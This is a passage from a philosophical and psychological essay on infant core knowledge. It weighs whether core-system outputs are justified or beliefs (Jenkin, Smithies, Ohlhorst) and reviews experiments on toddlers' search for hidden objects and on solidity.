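3. The inputs and constraints are epistemic reasons, and the outputs are based on them.
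4. So the outputs have an epistemic status.

An epistemic reason bears on whether something is true, not on whether believing it would be pleasant or useful. A state is based on a reason if the person has the state for that reason. If only a gloomy mood makes the man on the platform believe that his train is cancelled, his belief is not based on what the board shows, even if he can see it. Jenkin does not claim that only states based on reasons have an epistemic status. A belief that comes from wishful thinking may be unjustified because it isn't based on a reason.

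The constraints in step 2 are the principles of the core system, which Jenkin writes as a single conditional. Suppose a baby watches a ball fly through the air. The input, produced by early visual processing, represents a sphere moving in a smooth arc. The conditional is that if something moves like this, it is bounded and solid, holds together, follows a continuous path, interacts with other things by contact, and falls when nothing supports it. Applying the conditional to the input gives the output, which represents the ball as an object with all these properties. The baby will then expect the ball to bounce off a wall, stay in one piece and end up on the floor.

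The light reaching the baby's eyes could not produce these expectations alone, because something that wasn't solid could reflect the same pattern. The system must therefore supply the information about solidity. It seems to supply this information together with other expectations about objects, since infants who see that something does not hold together stop expecting it to move continuously.

Step 3 is the most controversial. The system's transition has the form of a valid inference: if A then B; A; therefore B. But a person can believe both premises and come to believe the conclusion only because of a bang on the head, in which case her conclusion isn't based on the premises. Jenkin thinks the core system is different because it produces its output when and only when the cues support it.

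A critic could accept all of this and say that the inputs merely cause the outputs, as hearing the word "crime" may make someone think of punishment without giving her any reason to. Jenkin replies that mere association would not explain why the system's inputs are good evidence for its outputs, or why infants respond so sensibly when an expectation fails. In a 2015 experiment by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, 11-month-olds saw a ball apparently pass through a wall, or a truck apparently roll off a ledge without falling. They tended to bang the ball and drop the truck, as if to test whether the ball was solid and the truck would fall. Jenkin thinks that the infant's core system represents the ball as solid while her visual experience shows it doing something a solid ball couldn't do, and that the infant bangs it to find out whether it is solid.

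These replies don't fully answer the critic. A core system that drew badly supported conclusions would have been little use to our ancestors, so evolution would favour one whose transitions usually led to the truth, whether or not they were based on reasons. A pocket calculator follows the laws of arithmetic because an engineer built it that way, but nobody thinks its answers are justified beliefs or anything like them. The infants' banging is better evidence about what they can do with an output than about how the system arrived at it.

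Jenkin has stronger support for the claim that people can base a state on reasons they aren't aware of. In a 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 2, there is a 4". The experimenters then flashed up "There is a 2" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to see it consciously. Participants recognised a 4 faster than when the hidden sentence was irrelevant. A hidden "There is a 4" did not help them recognise a 2, so the effect didn't come from a simple association between the two numbers. The participants seem to have drawn an inference from a premise they did not know they had seen. If so, infants' unawareness of how their core systems work neither refutes nor supports step 3.

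### The objection from modularity

The core object system is modular, so most of what a person knows doesn't affect it. One might object that only states sensitive to a person's reasons can be justified or unjustified. We don't call a knee-jerk reflex unjustified, because no reason could have changed it.

Jenkin replies that using too few reasons can make a state unjustified, but does not exempt it from criticism. She imagines someone who accepts various pieces of evidence that the atmosphere is warming but believes global warming is a hoax solely because of what she hears on one television channel. We call this person's belief unjustified because she ignores so much of her own evidence.

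But this person could take the other evidence into account, while a core system cannot. Jenkin's second example avoids this difference. Some psychologists think people have a module for detecting cheats, which automatically classifies a sixteen-year-old drinking beer as breaking a rule. Jenkin thinks this judgement is justified even though a module produced it. Other psychologists doubt that the module exists. Even if it does, someone who learns that the drink is ginger beer will withdraw the accusation, so her judgement is still sensitive to reasons that the module didn't use.

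The physicist who knows about magnets is a harder case for Jenkin. If core principles are fixed, the physicist's core expectation that a paper clip will not move until something touches it does not change in response to evidence she has, just like the belief about global warming. Jenkin's reply therefore seems to imply that the physicist has an unjustified expectation whenever she picks up a magnet. Yet it would be strange to think she is even slightly irrational.

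Jenkin could answer that people can be irrational without choosing to be, as when someone books two appointments for the same time. But that person can correct the mistake once she notices it, and we would think her very odd if she didn't. The physicist has noticed the conflict and can do nothing about it, so she is more like someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and still sees one as longer. This suggests that core outputs are on the perceptual side of the traditional contrast, at least in adults who know better. An infant has no contrary evidence to ignore, so her case is less clear.

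### Smithies's criterion

The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks that rational criticism applies only to states with the right connection to consciousness. He starts from a contrast like the one between the physicist and the woman with two appointments. In a blog post about his 2019 book, Smithies observes that someone isn't irrational if her language system represents a principle of grammar that she believes to be false. She would be irrational if she also believed the principle, because beliefs ought to be consistent with one another.

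Smithies (2012), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, argues that conscious access alone explains this difference. Stich had distinguished beliefs by both conscious access and inferential integration. On Smithies's account, a state is subject to rational norms only if it is conscious or its content is accessible to consciousness as the content of a judgement, by which he means a conscious experience of taking something to be true. To believe that the shop is shut is to be disposed to judge that it is shut when you consider the question. You can believe this without thinking about the shop now or saying anything.

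A person's judgement doesn't express one of her subdoxastic states just because it happens to have the same content. If a linguist learns a rule of grammar from a book, her judgement that the rule is correct expresses what she read, not the rule stored in her language system.

Smithies thinks that reasoning in a modular system may still be open to rational assessment, and he cites Spelke's core systems and the supposed module for detecting cheats as examples. He and Jenkin agree about modularity but disagree about consciousness. For example, Jenkin thinks that a speaker's stored grammar helps to justify her verdict that "We often go walking on Sundays and then the have a picnic" is ungrammatical. On Smithies's account, the stored grammar can't help to justify her verdict, although her conscious impression that the sentence sounds wrong might.

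How Smithies's criterion applies to core outputs depends on whether they are conscious. Jenkin thinks they contribute to what we experience, because we see a ball as a solid thing that moves as a whole. If Spelke is right that core knowledge is unconscious, core outputs are subdoxastic by this criterion, even if they lead to conscious perceptions and judgements.

### Two cases that separate access from integration

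Access and integration usually go together, so Smithies imagines two cases in which one occurs without the other. Both are variations on Stich's example of a linguist who believes that if a certain rule belongs to the grammar of her language, Chomsky is mistaken.

In the first case, she has access without integration. When she considers the rule, she judges that it belongs to the grammar, but this state is cut off from her other beliefs, and she does not infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies thinks she is irrational, because what she accepts commits her to that conclusion. A state that creates such a commitment must be a belief, so a belief does not have to be integrated.

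In the second case, a state representing the rule is integrated but not accessible to her. It leads her to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but when she considers whether the rule belongs to the grammar, she is not disposed to judge that it does. Smithies thinks she is irrational here too, because she has drawn a conclusion without accepting the premise it depends on. The state doesn't commit her to the conclusion, so it is not a belief, however well integrated it is.

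Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, objects that these descriptions leave out too much. In the first case, it matters why the linguist fails to draw the conclusion. If something is interfering with a connection that normally works, her failure seems irrational. But if human minds are built so that states of this kind never combine with beliefs, it is much less clear that she has done anything wrong. Malmgren finds it implausible that rationality requires what we could not do without substantially rebuilding our minds.

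This objection shows how someone who ties belief to integration could accept Smithies's verdict. On Butterfill's definition, beliefs come into harmony unless something prevents it. If something prevents this in the linguist's case, she has a belief that isn't working as it should, which would explain why she seems irrational.

Smithies gives a more vivid version of the first case in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, such as their spouse. Smithies imagines an extreme case, Karl, who has this conviction but feels no anxiety and has no inclination to call the police. Karl is irrational both to be convinced of something so badly supported and to do nothing about it. Smithies argues that we can't explain this irrationality unless Karl believes that his spouse has been replaced. He seems to be right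 about Karl, but Malmgren's answer also works here. Capgras delusion very plausibly involves damage to normal functions, so the damage may be preventing a genuine belief from having its usual effects.

The second case matters more for core knowledge, since a baby might use a representation in several ways without being able to judge consciously that it is true. It also raises the question of whether people can have unconscious beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, an academic on a hiring committee sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but her votes suggest that she thinks they are worse. Smithies says that in some situations, such as when she is chatting in a bar, she may judge that foreign degrees are worse, in which case she has inconsistent beliefs. If she never judges this, Smithies thinks that she doesn't believe it, and that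 her beliefs are justified but she fails to act on them.

The example becomes more difficult if she also predicts that foreign graduates will struggle, checks their references more carefully, and advises her nephew not to study abroad. A single state now seems to combine with her other beliefs and serve several of her aims. We would naturally ask what evidence she has that foreign degrees are worse, and criticise her for having none. Smithies could reply that we are criticising her predictions about particular people, which are themselves conscious judgements. But this leaves out the mistake her predictions share, which an unconscious belief would explain better. Marley-Payne opposes putting conscious judgement ahead of action for related reasons.

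Howell raises a broader doubt in a review of Smithies's book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no conscious experience. Smithies thinks that a zombie's states could explain its behaviour but could never justify anything. Howell points out that a zombie would still have one kind of state in which it treats things as present and another in which it merely imagines them. He asks why the first kind could not justify beliefs as conscious perception does in us. Smithies's second case doesn't answer this, because most of us share his verdict only if we imagine a person whose mind is missing something she would normally have.

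In Ohio State University's *What Is It to Know Something, and Do Dogs Have Knowledge?*, Smithies finds it very plausible that a dog can gain knowledge by seeing or smelling food in its bowl. He thinks that birds can also gain knowledge from conscious perception, but treats it as an open question whether honey bees and desert ants are conscious. His account is hard to apply to particular animals. Suppose a crow goes back to its hidden food when it is hungry, leaves it alone when a rival is watching, and moves it when the ground floods. Someone who ties belief to integration could treat this as evidence that the crow believes the food is there. On Smithies's account, the crow believes this only if it is disposed to judge it consciously, and the behaviour is at best indirect evidence of that. His criterion may still be correct, but it gives us little help with infants and animals until we have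 a better test for consciousness.

### Core principles as hinges

Jenkin's argument is about outputs. She does not think the constraints themselves are based on reasons, because most are innate, but she leaves open whether they have some other epistemic status. In *Baby Logic*, Ohlhorst (2024) argues that they are hinge certainties, an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*.

Wittgenstein noticed that we have to take some things for granted to investigate or doubt anything else. A historian trying to date a battle doesn't first check that there is a world outside her own mind. If she seriously doubted it, she could not treat a letter or a ruined wall as evidence of anything. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn. He did not think these certainties count as knowledge. Some interpreters have suggested that some hinges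 are "animal certainties", which we have because we are living creatures. For example, people act all the time as if they have bodies, but few ever consider whether they do.

Ohlhorst illustrates the idea with a one-year-old, Leyla, who sees a ball roll into a tower of bricks and understands that the ball caused the tower to fall. The psychologist Albert Michotte had found that adults see one thing as causing another to move if the first reaches the second and slows or stops just as the second starts moving. In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed six-month-olds either an event of this kind or a similar one that didn't meet Michotte's conditions until the infants lost interest, then played the same event backwards. Infants who had seen the causal event became interested again, apparently because the object that had done the pushing was now being pushed.

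Ohlhorst compares the constraints to the axioms and rules of a logic, which stay the same, and the inputs to premises, which change from one occasion to the next. Leyla's representation that the ball knocked the tower down can be justified, but she takes for granted the rule that leads her from what she sees to that conclusion.

Ohlhorst argues against several reasons for thinking that the rule is more than a hinge. It cannot be knowledge, because core principles are only roughly accurate. For example, people see dots on a screen as pushing one another, although nothing is being pushed. A six-month-old baby has not had time to collect enough evidence to justify the rule. Later evidence could not justify it either, because the child would be relying on the rule to recognise the causes that were supposed to confirm it. Some philosophers think that a belief is justified if a reliable process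 produced it, but a core principle governs a process and isn't the result of one. Ohlhorst also doubts that evolution is a reliable source of truths, because a creature may be safer if it sometimes detects things that aren't there.

People can discover that some core principles are false, and this is the most serious objection to calling those principles hinges. A hinge is supposed to support a person's whole way of thinking, so it is hard to see how she could reject it and go on thinking. Ohlhorst answers that we can't stop relying on core principles even when we know they are inaccurate, although our beliefs can limit where we apply them.

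This answer works better for the general assumption that there are causes than for the contact principle, which is a weaker example of a hinge. It is hard to imagine planning anything without assuming that some events cause others, but the physicist plans experiments with magnets without assuming that causes act only by contact. Her core system may go on using that principle, but a state can be impossible to get rid of even if the rest of her thinking doesn't depend on it.

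Ohlhorst still doesn't think hinges are arbitrary. He follows the philosopher Crispin Wright in arguing that we can be entitled to trust something we can't justify. On Wright's version, a person must be able to understand the argument for trusting her hinges, which rules out babies. Ohlhorst proposes a simpler entitlement, on which we may trust our hinges because we could not think at all without them, provided that we are at least minimally aware of the relevant ability at work. He thinks babies meet this condition. But Spelke claims that core systems work without awareness, which suggests that babies don't meet it, unless it is enough for them to be aware of what they perceive as a result.

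### Justified states that are not beliefs

Butterfill and others deny that core knowledge is knowledge, and these accounts support them about the principles. On Ohlhorst's account, even a true principle would not be knowledge, because nothing justifies it. On Smithies's, a principle that is inaccessible to consciousness cannot be justified. Jenkin allows that principles might have some kind of justification, but the false ones would still not be knowledge.

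The accounts disagree about the outputs of core systems. If Jenkin is right, a baby's representation of a ball behind a screen could be true and well justified. But most philosophers think that knowledge also requires belief, so the representation would be knowledge only if it were also a belief. On Smithies's account, an unconscious output could not be justified. The baby might still know that there is a ball in front of her if she consciously saw it and judged that it was there. Her knowledge would then be an ordinary belief that her core system had helped to cause.

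Smithies and Jenkin also differ on whether a state can have an epistemic status without being a belief. Smithies now argues that any state subject to the norms of belief is a belief. He describes three kinds of norm: beliefs should fit what we perceive, guide our actions in the light of what we want, and cohere with one another. But Jenkin's argument concerns only how well the input and the constraints support an output. A core output could be criticised for lacking that support even if it made no sense to criticise it for failing to guide a search. Similarly, a man's fear of a dog can be unreasonable when he can see that the dog is old and asleep behind a fence, although fear isn't a belief. So it is at least possible for a state to be justified without being a belief.

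Malmgren is drawn to a different view, on which some states that aren't accessible to consciousness can justify the beliefs they are well enough integrated with, but cannot be justified themselves. Core outputs might be like this. They would then be unjustified justifiers, as perceptions are on the traditional view, but they would justify beliefs because of how the rest of the mind uses them, not because of how they feel.

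Either way, justification is a poor guide to whether core outputs are beliefs, because an output's justification depends largely on how the core system produced it, while the tests that Stich, Evans and Butterfill proposed depend on what a person can do with it afterwards. Jenkin also thinks infants use these outputs as premises, because they have no other concept of an object to reason with, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

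## Whether core representations guide search, action and judgement

If infants can use the outputs of core systems as premises, those outputs should affect what children do as well as where they look. Toddlers can point, open doors and fetch things, so they should be able to use a shelf's solidity to find a toy that has landed on it. They usually can't until they are about two and a half, or three in some tasks.

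### The ball and the shelf

In *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) tested 153 two-year-olds using tasks adapted from a 1992 study by Spelke and her colleagues. In the earlier study, four-month-olds watched an object fall behind a screen towards a shelf. They looked longer when the object appeared beneath the shelf than when it appeared on top.

In the first search experiment, children saw a ball fall behind a screen three times and land on the floor of a small stage. The experimenter then put in a shelf, placed one cup on it and another directly below, and dropped the ball behind the screen again. Of 30 two-year-olds, 12 looked in the upper cup. The others chose the lower one, which the ball could have reached only by going through the shelf.

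When another 30 children had to guess, 25 chose the upper cup, probably because it was easier to reach, so the children had no general preference for the lower cup. They also didn't assume that falling things always end up at the bottom, since 80% of a third group, who had seen the ball land on the shelf from the start, chose the upper cup. The two-year-olds seemed to search wherever they had seen the ball land before. Fourteen of 15 children aged about two and a half searched correctly.

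A second experiment used no cups and left both ends of the shelf in view. An experimenter dropped a toy frog behind a column with two curtained windows, one above the other. When the experimenter had just added the shelf, 12 of 15 two-year-olds searched below it. When the experimenter had just removed it, all 12 other children searched where it had been, although nothing there could now hold the frog up. These children had already shown that they could fetch the frog from either window after seeing it there.

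The direction of movement made little difference. When an object rolled sideways towards a barrier, 16 two-year-olds pointed to the correct side 47% of the time on the first trial with the barrier, which is about chance. Children of two and a half were right 75% of the time.

In the last experiment, 20 two-year-olds searched for the frog without first seeing it land repeatedly in one place. They were right on 45% of trials, where chance was 50%, so a habit of returning to the old place cannot fully explain the errors. Hood and colleagues admit that this version also had problems. The shelf was added and removed between trials, and the children had just played a guessing game with the same windows, which may have encouraged them to keep guessing.

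### Four doors

Berthier and colleagues (2000), in *Where's the ball?*, rolled a ball down a ramp behind a screen with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball and stuck up above the screen, so to find the ball the child only had to open the door next to the wall. Three-year-olds did this reliably, but children aged two or two and a half did not. All of them could find a toy that the experimenter had put behind a door from the front. In a later review, *Object and event representation in toddlers*, Keen and Shutts (2007) report that none of the two-year-olds did better than chance (25%), and only three of the 16 children aged two and a half did.

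Toddlers are still sensitive to solidity, as infants are. Hood, Cole-Davies and Dias (2003), in *Looking and search measures of object knowledge in preschool children*, gave the same children a looking task and a search task. When the children only watched, they looked longer if the object appeared to have gone through the wall. When they had to find the object themselves, most three-year-olds succeeded, but significantly fewer two-and-a-half-year-olds did. The time children spent looking at the impossible outcomes was unrelated to how well they searched. That lack of association is weak evidence by itself, since children's looking times vary for many reasons.

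The object in this study always rolled from the same direction, so the impossible outcome was also the less familiar one. Clay Mash and colleagues corrected this in 2006 with a ramp that could tilt either way. As Keen and Shutts describe it, two-year-olds watched a puppet open a door and find no ball. They looked longer when the puppet had opened the door where the ball should have been. When the screen then went up to show the ball beyond the wall, they did not look longer than usual, perhaps because they already knew the ball was not where it should be.

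Toddlers of the same age respond to solidity when they watch but not when they search, which Butterfill's view predicts. On the isolation reading, a core system computes where the ball must be, but the processes that plan a search cannot use the result.

Hood and colleagues point out that encapsulation would not explain this, since even an encapsulated visual system should output the object's location, and that information should guide reaching. They doubt that evolution would favour a process whose results do not guide action. This is reasonable but not decisive, because a process that only drew a baby's attention to odd events might still help her learn.

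### Holding back the wrong reach

Perhaps toddlers know where the ball is but cannot stop themselves from opening a different door. Executive control, the ability to plan and to hold back habitual responses, develops slowly. In *Visuospatial Reasoning in Toddlers*, Price (2009) gave children aged between two and a half and three the door task and four others. Success on the door task correlated with success on a task that required them to hold back a response (r = 0.51), but not with performance on two tests of working memory or a test of recognition memory. In 58% of their errors, children went back to a door that had just been correct or kept trying a favourite door.

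But a child who has no idea where the ball is may also go back to her favourite door. We therefore cannot tell from the errors whether she knew where the ball was but followed her habit anyway, or followed it because she did not know. A better test is to interfere with the habit and see whether she then searches correctly.

Weighting children's arms seems to help them search in the right place. In a 2008 study by James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer, an experimenter's closed hand passed under three cloths in turn and left a ball under the middle one, where it made a visible bump. Of the 29-month-olds tested, 45% searched there and half went to the last cloth. With weights on their wrists, 78% searched under the bump. Rivière thinks the weights disrupt an automatic reach towards where they last saw the hand.

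Arterberry, Hespos and Herth (2017), in *Integration of Thought and Action*, tested weighted wristbands with 35 two-year-olds, using both the cloths and the four doors. The wristbands did not help at first, but after an initial attempt at searching, children who wore them did better than chance.

This is some evidence against the isolation reading, since heavier arms should make no difference if search cannot use the core system's output at all. But the benefit was delayed, and each group had only about 16 children. Children can also see where the ball is from the bump in the cloth, so the results with the cloths do not show whether they can search on the basis of solidity.

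### Memories too weak to reach for

Yuko Munakata and colleagues proposed in 1997 that a child needs a stronger representation of a hidden object to reach for it than to look longer when it goes missing. On this account, a single representation strengthens with age and affects looking first and reaching later, with no barrier between the two.

Shinskey (2002), in *Infants' Object Search*, found evidence that fits this proposal. She put toys into a bowl of water or a bowl of milk, so infants could retrieve them by reaching in, without lifting a cover. Six-month-olds retrieved the toy on 83% of trials in water but only 27% in milk. If a small part of the toy stuck out of the milk, they retrieved it on 85% of trials. Among ten-month-olds, visibility made no reliable difference. Trouble lifting covers therefore cannot fully explain why younger infants don't search.

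The six-month-olds also spent 40% of the time looking away from the bowl when the milk hid the toy, compared with 5% when the toy was under water. If they had a strong representation of the toy but couldn't use it to guide reaching, we might expect them to keep looking where the toy had gone. A weak memory of the toy explains their loss of interest better.

Shinskey and Munakata (2003) compared objects hidden by darkness with objects hidden by a cover, since infants appear to search in the dark at an earlier age. The graded account can explain this age difference if the sight of a cover competes with the memory of the object. It has more difficulty explaining the experiment Butterfill cites, in which five-month-olds did not look longer when an object hidden by darkness failed to reappear. If looking always needs a weaker representation than reaching does, infants who can reach for such an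 object should also look longer when it is missing.

Weak memory doesn't seem to be the main problem for two-year-olds either. They readily find toys under covers, and they fetched the frog from behind Hood's curtains when they had seen it there. They have trouble when they must work out the hiding place from the position of a shelf or a wall.

### Following the ball and missing the wall

Even that difficulty may have little to do with solidity. In a 2003 experiment, Mash and colleagues let children watch the ball roll down the ramp and stop at the wall before lowering the screen. The children had seen where the ball was, so they no longer had to infer anything. Still, Keen and Shutts report that only two of 18 two-year-olds and seven of 18 children aged two and a half did better than chance.

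Two-year-olds could find the ball if they followed it and kept their eyes on the right door until they opened it, but if they glanced away, they usually chose another door. They lost track of something they had plainly seen, so their failure does not point to a special barrier around the outputs of a core system. This weakens the door task as evidence for isolation.

Heidi Kloos and colleagues recorded two-year-olds' eye movements and found that they looked at the wall on only 20% of trials. Even when they did, they chose correctly 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Keen and her colleagues tried wrapping the wall in flashing red lights, making the ball hit it with a loud clunk, and replacing it with a human hand that caught the ball. None of these changes improved their performance by more than a few percentage points.

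Shutts, Keen and Spelke (2006), in *Object boundaries influence toddlers' performance in a search task*, tested whether toddlers track objects the way adults do. When adults attend to part of an object, their attention spreads to the rest of it, and while tracking a moving object they tend to ignore stationary things that block the view. If toddlers do the same, seeing part of a hidden object should help them find it more than seeing the wall. The experimenters rolled a toy car behind a screen with two doors, and sometimes attached a fluffy pompom to the car with a wire antenna. Sixteen two-year-olds took part in each version.

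| What marked the correct door | Correct searches (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| The car's pompom, high above the screen | 62% |
| The car's pompom, visible through a window in the door | 95% |
| The car's pompom or flag in one window, with a similar object unattached to the car in the other | 91% |
| The wall, visible through a window in the door | 52% |

The children were not just choosing the door with something interesting behind it, since they did equally well when both windows had something in them. They also did not simply go where they had last seen movement. Distance does not explain their difficulty with the wall either, because the wall was as close to the car as the pompom with which they had succeeded.

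Shutts and colleagues conclude that toddlers' search depends on attention mechanisms they share with adults. If so, at least one output of the core object system is available for search. The children treated the pompom and the unseen car as a single object that was still there, and they used this to choose a door. They failed to connect the car with a separate object that had stopped it.

Making that connection easier seems to help. Gresham and Kloos (2009), in *Toddlers' Problem Solving*, used a longer wall that showed both above and below the screen. Both visible parts moved together as the experimenter slid the wall along the ramp, so the children could see that it crossed the ball's path. Thirteen children opened the correct door 67% of the time with the longer wall and 48% with the shorter one, where chance was 25%. They always used the longer wall second, but practice does not explain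 the difference, because 12 other children who used the shorter wall twice hardly improved. But the children were aged from two to just over three, so some may have been old enough to solve the usual task.

Two-year-olds can also make some use of solidity when nothing hides the ramp. In a 2005 study by Kloos and Keen, 17 children had to place a doll where it could catch the ball. After the experimenter tilted the ramp in a new direction, the children placed the doll correctly 49% of the time, although they could have put it anywhere along the 75-centimetre ramp. When a screen with four doors hid the ramp, they were right only 32% of the time, which was no better than chance.

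The children used information about where the ball would stop to place the doll, Lorie, in advance, rather than to search for something. This would be surprising if their representation of solidity could affect only where they looked. But they had already seen the ball stop at the wall several times, and may have learned this as an ordinary fact about the game. Their most common mistake was to put Lorie next to the wall on the wrong side, where she had belonged before the ramp changed direction.

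### How well the looking-time findings have replicated

Alternatively, infants may not form a specific expectation about where the ball should be. The psychologist Marshall Haith suggested in 1998 that looking longer might reflect only a vague impression that something is wrong. Toddlers' failures would then be less puzzling, because they could not work out which door to open from such an impression.

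Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2021), in *Eye tracking provides no evidence that young infants understand path obstruction*, tested this by recording exactly where infants looked. They closely followed a 1992 experiment in which Spelke and her colleagues found that infants of two and a half months looked longer when a rolling ball ended up beyond a wall. If infants recognise that the ball is in an impossible place, they should look at the ball in particular.

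Nineteen four-month-olds looked at the impossible outcome for an average of 6.95 seconds and the possible one for 5.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not look reliably longer at the ball itself either. In a second experiment, 28 infants saw two balls at once, one stopped by the wall (the possible position) and one beyond it. They looked longer at the ball stopped by the wall, apparently because they had not seen a ball there before.

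Bremner and colleagues conclude that infants respond mainly to novelty. Their first experiment is not strong evidence against the original finding, because the difference was in the predicted direction and infants varied so much that a sample of 19 could miss a modest effect. They also showed the initial event only six times, rather than until the infants were bored. The second experiment did continue until the infants were bored, but it used two balls, which might make infants wonder about things that one ball would not.

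In the 1990s, Leslie Cohen and colleagues had already reported difficulty replicating infants' sensitivity to solidity, and other teams have failed to reproduce related findings, including some from the rotating-screen experiments. Hood and colleagues, however, cite several successful experiments, some with infants as old as eight months. Several methods provide evidence that young infants represent hidden objects, but the evidence that they understand solidity at two to four months is less secure.

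The case for isolation therefore seems better based on toddlers, who are old enough to search and also look longer at violations of solidity. Mash's two-year-olds must have noticed more than that something was wrong, because they responded differently to an empty space beside the wall than to one elsewhere. But they may not have worked out that the ball should be beside the wall until the door opened and they saw that it wasn't.

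Hood and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, suggesting that children can judge whether an outcome makes sense before they can predict it. In another study that Spelke co-wrote, two-year-olds said that an object "looks silly" when it shoots off a cliff and falls straight down, but when asked beforehand where it would land, they chose the place directly below the edge. If toddlers have not yet worked out where the ball is behind the screen, the core system has no expectation to keep isolated. But the doll study suggests that toddlers can make some predictions, at least when they can see everything that matters.

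### When the wall begins to count

By age three, children take the wall into account, even when they can see where the ball goes. Haddad, Kloos and Keen (2008), in *Conflicting cues in a dynamic search task*, tested 49 three-year-olds using a transparent screen with four opaque doors, so the ball was briefly visible between doors. When it stopped at the wall as usual, children chose the correct door on about three quarters of trials.

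The experimenters then used a hidden stop to make the ball end up somewhere else. For one group, it stopped two doors before the wall, and success fell to 46%. In 61% of their errors, these children opened the door by the wall. For the other group, the ball seemed to go through the wall and stopped two doors past it. These children were right 60% of the time, and only 16% of their errors were at the wall.

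Most three-year-olds gave up the assumption that the wall would stop the ball when they had seen it fail to do so, but many kept the assumption when they had not. They seem to have used the assumption as a belief, but they may have learned it from the experimenter, who had shown them the ball stopping at the wall and told them that it did, rather than drawn it from the core system. Success at three therefore does not prove that the core system's output has become available, nor does failure at two prove that it was isolated.

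### Throwing, tilting and physics experts

Adults can tell us what they think, and poor attention or weak memory is less likely to explain their mistakes. In *Inferential Isolation Is a Barrier to Understanding Cognitive Development*, Butterfill claims that fast processes produce conclusions about how objects move without drawing on what people learn from their culture (encapsulation), and that these conclusions do not show up in what people say (isolation). He cites three studies of adults and older children.

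In 1993, the psychologists Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening asked people to send a ball off a raised platform so that it would land on a target on the floor. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that leaves horizontally at speed *v* from height *h* travels a distance *v*√(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A platform four times as high therefore halves the speed needed to reach a target at the same distance. Even young children adjusted their throws in roughly the right way for height and distance. But when asked to rate the speed needed instead of producing it, many children and some adults got the effect of height wrong.

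In 1992, Kaiser, Proffitt, Whelan and Hecht compared still pictures with animations. In one problem, a pendulum's string breaks and the viewer has to recognise the path the weight will take. People judged such simple motions better when they saw them animated, but animation helped much less with complicated motions, such as those of spinning bodies.

In a 1999 study by Schwartz and Black, people considered two glasses of equal height, one wide and one narrow, with water at the same level. Many answered wrongly when asked which glass they would have to tilt further before the water poured out. But when they closed their eyes and tilted each glass until the imagined water reached the rim, they correctly tilted the narrow one further.

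These studies probably do not involve core systems. Spelke's object system covers principles such as solidity, which would not help anyone decide how fast to throw a ball or how far to tilt a glass. People may have learned to do both from experience, and could be relying on motor skills or mental imagery. The studies may be more relevant if the core system is more like a general physics engine, as in Ullman and Tenenbaum's model. Butterfill could also reply that some core knowledge is broadly motor or perceptual, but we would still need to show that core outputs are isolated in the same way.

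The studies also differ in how far they show a process to be isolated from judgement. In the pendulum problem, people who saw the animation could say which path looked right, so the result of the visual process reached their judgement, though they couldn't obtain it from a still picture. Someone who has tilted both glasses can also notice that one hand turned further and draw the correct conclusion. In both cases, the process needs the right conditions to run, but people can use what it produces. Throwing is a better example of isolation, because people go on giving wrong answers about speeds that they can produce correctly.

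When a moving object suddenly vanishes, people tend to remember it as having gone slightly further than it did, and the size of this error can indicate how they expected it to move. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty used this error to study physics experts in 2001. For rising objects, the experts' errors resembled those of people who knew little physics. The errors fitted the old idea that a thrown object carries an impetus that gradually runs out, and runs out sooner if the object is heavy. Yet the experts gave Newtonian answers when they had time to reason.

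This is good evidence of encapsulation, since years of training had not changed the quick response. It is weaker evidence of isolation, because the experts may have had access to the result and rejected it, as people can with the Müller-Lyer illusion.

### Which outputs appear isolated

The representation of a hidden object as still being there seems the least isolated output. Infants reach for objects in the dark and crawl towards hidden crackers, and two-year-olds can use a pompom to find an unseen car. These uses all involve getting hold of the object, so they don't cover the range that Evans and Butterfill require, but they go well beyond looking longer.

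Expectations based on solidity are more doubtful. They affect two-year-olds' looking but seldom their searching, and of these experiments, only the doll study suggests that children of that age can use them for anything else. But poor attention to the wall and difficulty with prediction currently explain the search failures at least as well as isolation does. The clearest case of isolation is in adults' throwing, but the information involved probably doesn't come from a core system.

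A better experiment could start from Hood's frog and shelf, because two-year-olds can fetch the frog from either window when they have seen it there. The experimenter would leave the ends of the shelf in view, let the child press on the shelf, and drop the frog without first letting her see it land repeatedly in one place. An eye tracker would record which window she looked at before anyone lifted a curtain. If she looked at the correct one, she would already have used the shelf to work out where the frog was.

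On some trials, she would then choose a window to get the frog. On others, the falling toy would be a noisy one she disliked, and she would have to choose the other window to get a sticker without setting it off. If she does not look at the correct window in advance, she has probably failed to notice the shelf or to predict where the toy would land. If she looks at the correct window but chooses better after a shorter delay or with weights on her wrists, weak memory or poor control is the more likely explanation. If the isolation reading is right, she will look at the correct window and still choose at random in both kinds of trial, however much time and help she has.

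## How core knowledge contributes to later beliefs

Children come to believe much of what their core systems represent. A four-year-old can tell you that a ball won't go through a wall, and she can use this to find the ball or fence in a toy pig. If core outputs are available to reasoning, she could have formed this belief by generalising from expectations she already had. If they are isolated, she could not have used them as premises, and it is much less clear how they helped. Almost everyone in this debate thinks core systems help children learn, but some explanations of how they help work only if core outputs are available to reasoning. Evidence about how children learn is therefore also evidence about whether core outputs are isolated.

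### Toys that break the rules

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested whether infants learn more about an object that has just violated a core principle. In the first experiment, 40 eleven-month-olds each saw one event. Half saw a toy roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall whose top showed above the screen. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy was either resting against the near side of the wall or beyond it, as if it had passed through. The other half saw the experimenter hide a toy behind the left of two screens. When she lifted both screens, the toy was either where she had put it or on the right. All the infants had ten seconds to look at the outcome, and those who saw an impossible one looked no longer than the others.

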